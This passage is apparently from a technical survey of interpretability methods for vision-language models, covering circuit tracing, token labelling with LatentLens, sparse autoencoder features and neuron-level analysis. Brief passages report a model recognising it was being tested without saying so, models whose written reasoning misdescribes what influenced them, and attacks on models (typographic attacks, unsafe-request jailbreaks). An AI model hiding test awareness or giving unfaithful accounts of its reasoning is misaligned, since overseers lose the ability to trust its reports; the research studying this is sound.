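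Accuracy on one class is as lenient a test here as it was for the certified circuits, but two further results make these circuits more convincing. Combining the circuits for two classes let the model sort pictures between them without extra training. The researchers also used circuits to counter typographic attacks, in which a misleading word written on a picture changes how the model classifies it. Weakening the attack-related signal along the circuit reduced the success of large-text attacks on OpenCLIP from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection. When the word appeared in a border around the picture, the defence reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

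Repeated searches for the same class produced circuits that shared 60 to 80% of their edges. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model and suggest thinking of a range of plausible circuits instead of a single correct one.

Researchers could not simply place such a circuit before an attribution graph. An edge in the circuit shows that two attention heads are connected but not which concept passes between them, whereas the Gemma 3 graphs are made of concepts. Researchers would also have to score the circuit differently. ViT-B produces a score for each class, but Gemma 3's encoder produces 256 vectors that it passes to a language model, so an encoder circuit would have to be judged by its effect on the language model's reply. Different questions about the same picture might need different parts of the encoder.

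### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for other language models, and Yang and colleagues extended the software to handle Gemma 3's images. People still have to interpret the circuits, which Anthropic estimated took a few hours per circuit even for prompts of tens of words. Gemma 3 turns a single picture into 256 tokens, which is longer than those prompts.

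The company's interpretability team has since changed direction. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team previously aimed to fully understand how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, the team has turned towards research that should help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have already behaved in unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to know what led to those actions.

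One newer tool doesn't use a graph. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it helped identify cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. A description can reveal what information a state contains, but it doesn't trace the steps that produced the state. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require the description to be true, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

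In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers remain optimistic about the original aim. Cammarata argues that the field made its task harder by training second networks to stand in for the models it studies, and that researchers can study a model's own neurons instead. Tracing circuits through neurons would avoid the gap between Gemma 3 and its replacement. But in the text models that Ameisen and colleagues tested, graphs built from strongly active neurons did substantially worse than those built from either kind of transcoder.

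## Putting words to the tokens an image becomes

People named the features in the Gemma 3 graphs by hand, from pictures that activated them. A less laborious approach skips features and labels each visual token with the words whose vectors it most resembles. If a token from the top of a church gets the label "clock", anyone can check the label against the photograph. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier versions of this approach compared the tokens with the wrong vectors, and that most visual tokens are readable as soon as they enter the language model.

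### Whether a token describes its own patch

A label is easy to check only if the token carries information about its own part of the picture. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that some tokens do not. In DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, about 2% of the output tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest, and most of these came from plain background. A simple classifier correctly identified an ordinary token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but a long token's position only 22.8% of the time. The long tokens were much more useful for classifying the whole picture. A classifier recognised the type of car in 85.2% of pictures from one long token, compared with 10.8% from one ordinary token.

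Darcet and colleagues concluded that the encoder reuses uninformative patches to store global information. When they gave it a few spare tokens, called registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of neurons and moved the vectors to a spare token without retraining. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) warns that registers may not be enough for encoders trained at larger scales.

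A VLM might therefore recognise a cat from tokens nowhere near the cat. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5 by replacing selected visual tokens with an average token. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong:

| Tokens replaced | Average number | Describing the picture | "Is there a …?" | Open question about the object |
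|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| On the object and next to it | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Most important by a gradient method | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about the object is mostly in the tokens that cover it, although some spills into neighbouring tokens. The choice of pictures favoured this result, because Neo and colleagues kept only those in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. This excluded scenes where the model could identify the object from the background.

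Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, also found that LLaVA-1.5 hardly needs the long tokens. Removing them changed its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8. They doubt that these tokens store global information, because the average long token was almost the same in 1,000 different pictures, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. But vectors with a similarity of 0.99 are still about 8 degrees apart, and if they are very long, that difference can be large enough for a classifier to use.

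Fan and colleagues call about another 30% of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens dead because they were nearly identical across pictures and the text positions made little use of them. Removing these tokens raised the average score to 53.7, while removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. A label on a dead token gives almost no information about the picture, even if it happens to fit.

### Three places to look for the words

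Each labelling method compares a token's state h with a list of reference vectors and returns the words that belong to the best matches. The methods differ in where the reference vectors come from:

- The nearest-input-word method uses the table of vectors that represent words when they enter the model.
- The logit lens treats h as if it had come from the last layer and converts it into scores for output words.
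- LatentLens uses the states that words reach inside the model when they appear in a caption.

The first and third methods measure cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths:

cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (|h| |r|)

Suppose a patch shows part of a construction crane, and its token is h = (1, 2, 2), which has a length of 3. The input table has only one vector for "crane", which must serve for both the machine and the bird. The four reference vectors below, all invented for this example, have a length of 5:

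| Reference | Vector | Cosine similarity to h |
|---|---|---|
| "ov" in the input table | (3, 0, 4) | 11/15 = 0.73 |
| "crane" in the input table | (4, 3, 0) | 10/15 = 0.67 |
| "crane" in "steel beams hanging from a crane" | (0, 3, 4) | 14/15 = 0.93 |
| "crane" in "a tall grey bird, probably a crane" | (0, 4, −3) | 2/15 = 0.13 |

The input table gives the meaningless fragment "ov" as the label. The captions give "crane" in the correct sense. The context has to come before the word, because a language model builds each word's state from what precedes it. Real similarities are much lower. In one model, the nearest input words scored between 0.07 and 0.15, while the best caption matches in some models clustered around 0.15 to 0.4.

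Krojer and colleagues took 2.99 million short captions from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with captions for individual regions. They ran the captions through each language model and saved states from eight layers, with at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry per layer. The saved states take up about 26 gigabytes per model. A random 1% of them worked nearly as well, with 67% of tokens judged interpretable in three models, compared with 72% for the full set.

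The logit lens can also return a word that would follow the correct label, because language models learn to predict the next word. For a picture of the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens could return "potato". Other labels reflect grammar more than the picture. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the logit lens returned commas, articles and prepositions for image patches. After the researchers removed a component common to text, it returned words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

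These weaknesses helped create the impression that visual tokens become readable only late in the model. Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to objects' own tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Even at the best layer for each picture, on average around layer 26 of 33, it identified the right object at only 23.7% of those tokens. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens from a plate yielded "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

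### Fifteen models

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They trained only the connecting network, so the language models never adapted to images. They also tested six finished VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer they examined, they sampled visual tokens at random, found the five best words for each, and asked GPT-5 whether any of the words fitted the picture.

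Averaged over all models and layers, the judge accepted 68% of tokens with LatentLens, 32% with nearest input words and 24% with the logit lens. With LatentLens, it accepted 86% for Molmo-7B-D but only 33 to 35% for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The older methods did better in some cases. Nearest input words scored 70% on Molmo-72B, against 78% for LatentLens, and the logit lens scored 60 to 80% in the late layers of the OLMo-based models.

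In November 2026, the researchers reported that a fault in the method had caused the sharp drops in three of the finished models. A few stored text states had become the nearest neighbours of most visual tokens, whatever the picture showed. The researchers removed these "hub neighbours" by standardising each dimension of the vectors, separately for images and text, so that every dimension had the same average and spread. The scores then stayed at roughly 50 to 80% across all layers. The low scores for the larger models had therefore been poor evidence of how those models represent images.

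### Closer to the middle layers than to the input

LatentLens also records which layer each matching text state came from. The visual tokens entering the language model mostly matched text from the middle layers. Most matches came from layer 8 with OLMo and SigLIP. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, most came from layer 16, no matter which layer the visual tokens were in. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. Their explanation is that the vision encoder has already combined information from across the picture, so a visual token enters the language model in a state that a word reaches only after several layers have added context to it.

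The exact layer is uncertain because the researchers saved text states only at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and near the end. Hub neighbours could also skew the matches towards one layer. Fan and colleagues found separate evidence that early layers do little for visual tokens. They retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the visual tokens entering at layer 5, and its average score was 53.3, slightly above the original 52.7. When the tokens entered at layer 10, the score fell to 51.3.

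The leap may partly explain why Nikankin and colleagues found late alignment when they compared images and text at the same depth. An image token that resembles layer-8 text on entry would score poorly in that comparison at earlier layers. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found early alignment by working from text to images. They took the vector for a written concept such as "Jupiter" in Gemma 3 and optimised an image until its representation pointed in the same direction. At layer 1, more than half of the images for animals, activities and seasons had recognisable features of the concept.

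An older idea also gives the middle layers a special role. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model brings different kinds of input, including languages, computer code, images and sound, into one shared space where similar meanings lie close together. The name comes from a theory that one region of the human brain links knowledge from the different senses. For images, their test was whether

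similarity(picture, its caption) > similarity(picture, unrelated caption)

When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. Wu and colleagues also found that using English words to change states in the shared space predictably altered the output for other kinds of input. The shared-space hypothesis is weaker than the claim that visual tokens look like words, because a picture can be closer to its own caption than to another caption and still be far from both.

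Shanbhag and colleagues make the stronger claim that visual tokens enter the model with more meaning than text tokens do. In PaliGemma's input table, the nearest neighbours of words such as "car" were variants of the same word, followed by unrelated fragments. The neighbours of a blueberry patch in a picture of a fruit bowl were visually related patches. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers compared words with a whole vocabulary but a hand-picked patch with other patches. Two patches could be neighbours just because they have a similar colour or texture.

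Shanbhag and colleagues also replaced eight visual tokens per picture with the most similar words, and attention to those positions rose. They infer that the model attends more to words because words still need processing. An unrelated word in the same position might have drawn just as much attention, so testing one would be a useful control.

Their finding that visual tokens hardly change inside the model holds for the nine VLMs with frozen language models, but not for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose language model was also trained on images. In the nine VLMs, visual tokens often kept a similarity above 0.8 to their entry state through the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the similarity for visual tokens fell from 0.96 to 0.10.

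### What counted as a fitting label

The 68% figure depends on a generous definition of a fitting label. GPT-5 received the whole picture, with a red box around the token's patch and the eight patches surrounding it. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words matched in any of three ways. A *concrete* match named something visible in the box, an *abstract* match named a related idea or activity, and a *global* match named something elsewhere in the picture. The prompt allowed abstract matches to relate to "the whole image context".

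About 65 to 75% of the matching words were concrete. This is a share of words, not of tokens, so we can't tell from it how far the 68% would fall if only concrete matches counted. The most common abstract matches were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which fit many photographs.

To check the judge, Krojer and colleagues labelled 1,020 examples themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for agreement that would occur by chance, which was about 51% here:

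κ = (0.844 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 0.68 means that GPT-5 applied the rule much as the researchers did. Their agreement can't show whether the rule was strict enough, because they used the same rule.

Allowing five attempts makes lucky matches more likely. If each word had a 10% chance of fitting a random picture, and the five chances were independent, at least one would fit 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of the time. Giving the judge one picture with the labels from another would measure luck directly, but Krojer and colleagues report no such test. It would be especially useful for comparing the methods, because LatentLens draws its words from photo captions, which are more likely to fit a random photograph than the fragments of computer code the other two methods can return.

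Two other experiments suggest how much luck might contribute. After 100 of the 12,000 training steps, when the connecting network had learned very little, LatentLens scored about 12%, so the caption vocabulary alone was not enough for a high score. But the researchers also trained a model only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, and LatentLens scored about 38% on it. The accepted labels were a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". The same pairing of OLMo and CLIP reached 72% after learning to write captions. That is well above both figures, but the meaningful gap may be closer to 34 points than to 60.

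Stricter scoring gives much lower numbers. Fan and colleagues checked whether tokens inside an object's outline had the object's official name among their five nearest input words. The name appeared for about 2% of these tokens on entry and about 10% after layer 7. This test is too strict as a general measure, because it rejects "fur" or "whiskers" as labels for a cat.

### Readable tokens and used tokens

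A visual token's label can be accurate but irrelevant to the model's answer. In most VLMs, the visual tokens come before the question and cannot attend to it. A token labelled "clock" therefore gets the same label whether the user asks about the clock or the weather, so the label can't show which information the model used to answer. Neo and colleagues found an apparent example of an irrelevant label in a photograph of apples, where the logit lens returned number words on background tokens, as if the model had stored a count there. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens afterwards.

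Interpretable tokens don't guarantee good captions. Tokens were about as interpretable in the VLMs built on DINOv2 as in those built on CLIP or SigLIP, but the DINOv2 models' captions averaged 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others.

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether their labels describe information the model uses. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some models behaved strangely and they considered the results too preliminary to publish.

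*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (Feucht, Krojer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a causal test with a different labelling method. The researchers identified the attention heads that let a VLM transcribe written words. When they forced these heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model said "feathers", so the heads could name things other than text. They then combined the heads' weights into one matrix, L, and applied it to a visual token before using the logit lens. This produced readable labels from the first layer. Under the same GPT-5 test, the method roughly matched LatentLens on three models and beat it by 40.5 points on LLaVA-NeXT-34B, one of the models with hub neighbours.

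An approximate inverse of L converts a word back into a direction in the visual tokens, which makes it possible to edit what the model perceives. To replace an ant with an iPod, the researchers changed each token's state h to

h − λ · v(ant) + α · λ · v(iPod)

where λ measures how much of the "ant" direction the token contains. Tokens with no trace of the ant stay almost unchanged. Qwen3-VL-2B then described an iPod resting on a green plant stem, with the ant's reddish-brown colour. Across 256 pictures, these edits worked better than edits made directly with the output vectors for the words.

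As with other steering, a successful edit does not show that the model normally relies on the direction. The researchers also edited every layer and usually had to add the new concept at several times the strength of the old one. They did not test the labels that LatentLens produces.

Captions also limit what LatentLens can find. People who describe photographs mostly name objects, and nouns made up 45 to 50% of the labels, while words for shapes and textures made up less than 1%. A visual token might record the exact curve of a handle or the grain of a piece of wood, but if no caption mentions such details, the method returns the nearest phrase available. Writing new captions helps a little. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the best phrases over six rounds, similarity rose for 17 of 20 tokens, by an average of 0.017 across all 20. The nearest caption is likely to fit less well for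 pictures unlike those in Visual Genome, such as specialised scientific images, and may be a poor description of anything the token contains. Learned feature dictionaries don't start from a list of words, but someone still has to name the features they find.

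## Searching for concepts shared by images and text

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a multimodal model hope to find features that represent the same concept, such as "cat", in both images and text. They could then use one label for both and trace the concept from the visual tokens to the words of the answer.

In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that a neuron in CLIP responded to both Spider-Man imagery and the word "spider". However, the researchers rendered text as images for CLIP's vision encoder, so the neuron connected drawings and photographs with pictures of writing rather than with text tokens. Anthropic came closer to finding concepts shared by images and text in 2024 with its model Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE trained only on text had features, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, that also responded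 to photographs.

### How a dictionary is trained

An SAE turns a state x from the model into a list of feature activities z, then rebuilds the state from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the whole set of directions is called a dictionary. In the simplest version, training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · Σ z

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any one input. λ sets their balance. Without the second term, the SAE could rebuild states accurately by using thousands of features at once, without any of them having to be interpretable. Many newer SAEs drop this term and keep only the K most active features.

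Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct a model's states less accurately when fewer features are active. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on states from CLIP's vision encoder. In one setup, the reconstructions explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. The researchers used 20, which left about a third of the variance unexplained.

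Because a feature usually gets its name from the pictures that activate it most, Pach and colleagues measured how consistent these pictures were. They averaged the similarity between pairs of pictures, as measured by a separate encoder, DINOv2, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures strongly activated the feature. A feature for close-up pictures of koalas scored 0.9. They then showed 71 people the top 16 pictures for two features at a time and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time.

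The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the best of the encoder's original units scored 0.01. This gap is less informative than it looks, because the researchers rescaled each unit's activity to run from 0 to 1 before weighting the pairs. An SAE feature is zero for most pictures, so most pairs drop out of its average. A unit with both positive and negative values gives an ordinary picture a moderate weight, so its score reflects almost the whole collection, even if the pictures that activate it most all show koalas.

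Steering provides better evidence that the features carry meaning in the model. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE after the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activity of a "pencil" feature at every visual token, the poem took on attributes of pencils and finally described only pencils. They also steered 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the image. The similarity between that word and the pictures that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. This rise was about half the gap between the average for random pairs of pictures and class names (0.185) and the average for correct pairs (0.283). But these features came from pictures alone, and the experiment doesn't show whether the word "pencil" in a prompt would activate anything similar.

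### Two features for one cat

Models such as CLIP turn each picture or caption into a single vector, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs closer together. Even so, the vectors for pictures are on average closer to each other than to those for captions, and the same is true of captions. This separation, called the modality gap, doesn't prevent matching, because a picture's own caption only has to be closer to it than other captions are.

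The gap can split a concept in two. Suppose a picture of a cat has the vector (4, 3) and the caption "a cat" has the vector (4, −3). The first number represents the cat, and the second separates pictures from text. Three possible dictionaries would give the following results, with errors and activities summed over the picture and the caption:

| Features in the dictionary | Squared error | Total activity | Loss if λ = 1 |
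|---|---|---|---|
| One shared "cat" at (1, 0) | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Shared "cat", plus "picture" at (0, 1) and "text" at (0, −1) | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| "Cat in a picture" at (0.8, 0.6) and "cat in text" at (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The third dictionary has the lowest loss, although it has no single feature for "cat". A person might prefer the second, which separates the animal from the medium, but it needs two active features for every input.

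In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this result for a simplified SAE. If each concept has different directions in pictures and text, and the dictionary has at least twice as many features as there are concepts, the best reconstruction gives each direction its own feature. With fewer features, training merges some directions into a compromise, like the shared "cat" feature in the example.

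Lee and colleagues tested whether real models have such different directions by training separate SAEs on image and text vectors from CLIP and three similar models. They then matched features that tended to be active for the same picture-caption pairs. Even the best-matched features usually pointed in different directions. For 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in the pictures, the average cosine distance between the picture feature and the text feature was 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees. Training randomness alone is unlikely to explain this, since features from two separately trained image SAEs, or two text SAEs, were closer together.

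Some earlier methods forced an image and its caption to activate the same features. Lee and colleagues show that this makes reconstruction worse, because one direction has to represent both. They prefer to train separate dictionaries and match the features afterwards. *SAVERA* (2026) is a compromise, with one shared encoder but separate decoders for images and text. "Cat" can then have the same position in the feature list for both but a different direction in each. Because *SAVERA* is trained to produce this correspondence, a match in its dictionary is weaker evidence that the original models already treated the image and text versions as one concept.

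### Features that work in pairs

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained a single dictionary on both kinds of input, using 600,000 image and caption vectors from each of four models. For each feature, they calculated the share of its activity that came from images:

modality score = average activity on images / (average on images + average on text)

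A score of 0.5 would mean equal use. Most features scored close to 0 or 1 in all four models, and the most active features were even more one-sided.

A feature used almost entirely for images or for text could still have a direction shared by both. When the researchers used each direction to tell image vectors from text vectors, a substantial number did little better than chance. They attribute the contradiction to the SAE's cut-off, which keeps only the most active features. If a direction gives slightly higher readings for images than for captions, its feature may regularly make the cut-off for images and just miss it for captions. The feature then looks purely visual, although some of the same information is present in the text vectors.

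To find features that correspond across the gap, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the bridge score. For features i and j, it is

bridge(i, j) = average of [z(i) on the image × z(j) on its caption] × cosine similarity of their directions

A high score requires the two features to be active for matching inputs and to point in similar directions. One visual feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of features for related descriptions, so visual and verbal concepts may not correspond one to one. The score also favours common features, because two features that are active for almost every input have a high average product whether or not they are related. The correlations that Lee and colleagues used avoid this problem.

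Matching becomes harder if a concept doesn't have a single direction even among images. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) examined whether concept directions stay the same across very different-looking kinds of images. It found that linear structure was often fragmented, though less so in modern encoders. A dictionary might therefore contain several visual features for one concept.

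These studies used the vectors that encoders produce for whole pictures and captions, so the split may be smaller inside a VLM's language model. For example, the transcoders trained on Gemma 3 had features in the middle and upper layers that responded to both the word "Mars" and pictures of the planet.

### Starting from a dictionary of text

In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside the language model. Their method, MMDiff, takes an SAE trained on a text-only model and continues training it on a VLM built from that model. Each feature keeps its index, so comparing its directions before and after this further training shows how far it changed. They trained on states at text positions, which receive image information through attention.

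They then searched for features involved in spatial relations, such as "left of". A feature had to pass four tests:

- Its direction was among the 25% that had changed most.
- It was active when the model answered questions about pictures.
- It was active more often for spatial questions than for general ones.
- It stayed active when a neutral prompt replaced the spatial question, so the spatial words alone could not explain it.

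In PaliGemma 2, about 1,400 of 416,000 features passed. To test a feature, the researchers removed its direction v (scaled to length one) from the states at every text position and in every layer, so that a state y became y − (y · v)v. Removing one of the top features reduced accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5-2B. Accuracy on general questions about pictures changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features in PaliGemma 2 reduced accuracy on the spatial questions by 0.5 points.

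Those averages describe the strongest cases, because the researchers ranked features by the size of the drop and tested each one on questions built from the examples that activated it most. A sweep of 1,061 features linked to unsafe requests gives a better idea of the typical effect. Removing a single feature reduced the success rate of attacks on PaliGemma 2 by 9.7 points on average, with almost no change in general accuracy. In a minority of cases, though, the model's output broke down instead of becoming a refusal.

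The tests for selecting features mattered as much as the dictionary. When the researchers chose features only by how often those features were active on spatial questions, removing one reduced spatial accuracy by 15.1 points and general accuracy by 25.9 points, which showed that such features were important to the model but not specifically spatial.

MMDiff provides the most direct evidence here for concepts shared by text and images. The features began in a text dictionary, and their activity fell when the researchers changed the picture and kept the words the same. But every evaluation included a picture. Describing the scene in words and then removing the "left of" feature would test whether the model still uses it for text.

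### Features that look better than they are

Retraining a dictionary can change it. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. When they matched the features of each pair of dictionaries as closely as possible, the average similarity was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical directions. Most of the instability came from rarely used features. The 512 most active of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of all activity, and their similarity was 0.92. The common features also persisted when the proportion of images to text in the training data changed greatly.

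This is reassuring for common concepts such as "red" or "two women", but less so for rare ones. Some of the unstable features had clear meanings, including yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Someone searching for an unusual behaviour may therefore need a feature that a second dictionary would not contain.

A feature can also be active on every example of a category but have little effect on the model's accuracy. Batra and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on LLaVA-MORE from a random start, with the same data and settings. Its ten highest-ranked spatial features were active on every spatial example, but they all came from one early layer, and removing them changed accuracy by an average of only +0.22 points. Removing the MMDiff features from the same model had reduced accuracy by 10.1 points.

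Even an untrained network might produce features that look meaningful. Similar photographs have similar pixels, and layers with random weights can preserve some of that similarity. An SAE trained on such a network's states could find a feature whose top pictures all show blue skies, though the network had learned nothing about skies. Pach and colleagues' consistency score can't rule this out, because it measures how alike the pictures are, not how the model uses them. Running the same SAE on an encoder before and after training would show how much of the score comes from learning. The pencil experiment is less open to this objection, since the feature changed what LLaVA wrote.

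### What a red heart does to computer code

Naming a feature after the pictures that activate it most assumes that a person would recognise what those pictures represent in the model. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) found cases where this assumption fails. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to write code that visits every item in a branching structure. Such code can use recursion, where a function calls itself, or iteration, where a loop repeats. The prompt included an unrelated picture of a coloured symbol and an instruction to look at it.

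Claude and GPT-5.4 never used recursion in 20 attempts without a picture, but both used it every time with a picture of a red heart. The researchers tried 288 symbols (24 shapes in 12 colours). Triangles, hearts and circles all made Claude more likely to use recursion, but branching arrows, which resemble the structure of a recursive program, did not. Gemini responded most to particular combinations of shape and colour, such as a pink plus sign.

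The researchers then replaced each symbol with a description, such as "an image of a yellow heart", repeated until it used about as many tokens as the picture. The effects of the descriptions correlated poorly with those of the pictures (−0.05 for Claude, 0.17 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for Gemini). Random noise and ordinary photographs caused no shift towards recursion. Rotating a symbol or shuffling its pixels greatly weakened the effect, so the models were responding to recognisable upright shapes.

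The models' own explanations were a poor guide to the symbols' effects. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked whether each symbol meant recursion or iteration, the answers correlated only weakly with the symbol's effect, at 0.22 to 0.31. When a symbol did change Gemini's behaviour, 71.5% of its written reasoning described the symbol as irrelevant. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that language models can report a privileged set of their internal representations in words, but can't report a much larger amount of their processing. If VLMs are similar, asking a model what a picture means would reveal only part of the picture's effect on the model.

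If an SAE had a feature for red hearts, it would be labeled "heart" based on the pictures that activate it most. The label would describe the input correctly but leave out the connection to recursion. That connection could belong to a visual "heart" feature separate from the feature for the word, which would explain why descriptions failed to reproduce it. It could also depend on a combination of shape and style that people have no word for. The experiments measured only the models' outputs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Either possibility would be hard to capture with caption-based labels.

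### The case for reading neurons directly

Some researchers would rather interpret a model's own neurons, which are fixed parts of the network, than train a dictionary that may differ from one training run to the next.

Cammarata, who worked on the multimodal neurons at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activity are counted separately. About 7% have two related functions, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models.

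Cammarata also proposes that neurons that seem to mix unrelated things develop in small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think the combination was arbitrary.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested such descriptions in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing it. The researchers could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated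 meanings.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also explain why a neuron that seems to mix unrelated concepts may be simple. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added the word "John". In a follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Single neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

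The number of neurons remains a problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay on fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of these neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. If each of Gemma 3's 256 visual tokens also needed 286,000, one picture would involve about 73 million neuron activations.

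More importantly for VLMs, this evidence comes from language models processing text and from InceptionV1, which only classifies images, so it doesn't cover states in which a language model has combined images with text. A neuron that consistently responds to "John" in text could respond to something quite different in visual tokens.

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, found apparently mixed neurons in CLIP's vision encoder. They used 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes, and one unit responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of properties that shared more units were also easier to confuse in the encoder's output, although the correlation was weak. But they measured the outputs of each MLP block, which go into the residual stream, while Cammarata's claim is about the hidden neurons inside the block. The original units that scored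 badly in the study by Pach and colleagues came from the residual stream or the final output, so they were not hidden neurons either. Both results are compatible with Linsefors, who expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons.

The best evidence so far on hidden neurons in VLMs gives less support to the idea of shared concepts. Nikankin and colleagues compared text and picture circuits and found almost no neurons in common at the positions that held the objects. Even if every neuron in those circuits had a clear meaning, a researcher would still have one set of neurons for the written tree and another for the pictured one.

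## Models trained on images and text together from the start

If an adapter-style model has separate neurons for trees in text and trees in images, this may be partly because its vision encoder and language model were trained separately. A model trained on images and text together has more opportunity to form one set of concepts for both. But it may lack a clear interface between encoder and language model, where researchers can inspect what the language model receives from an image.

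"Early fusion" has two meanings. *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) uses it for training that includes images from the start, as with Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) uses it for an architecture in which one transformer processes every kind of input as tokens. Kimi K3 fits only the first meaning, because it has a vision encoder.

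### Codes without definitions

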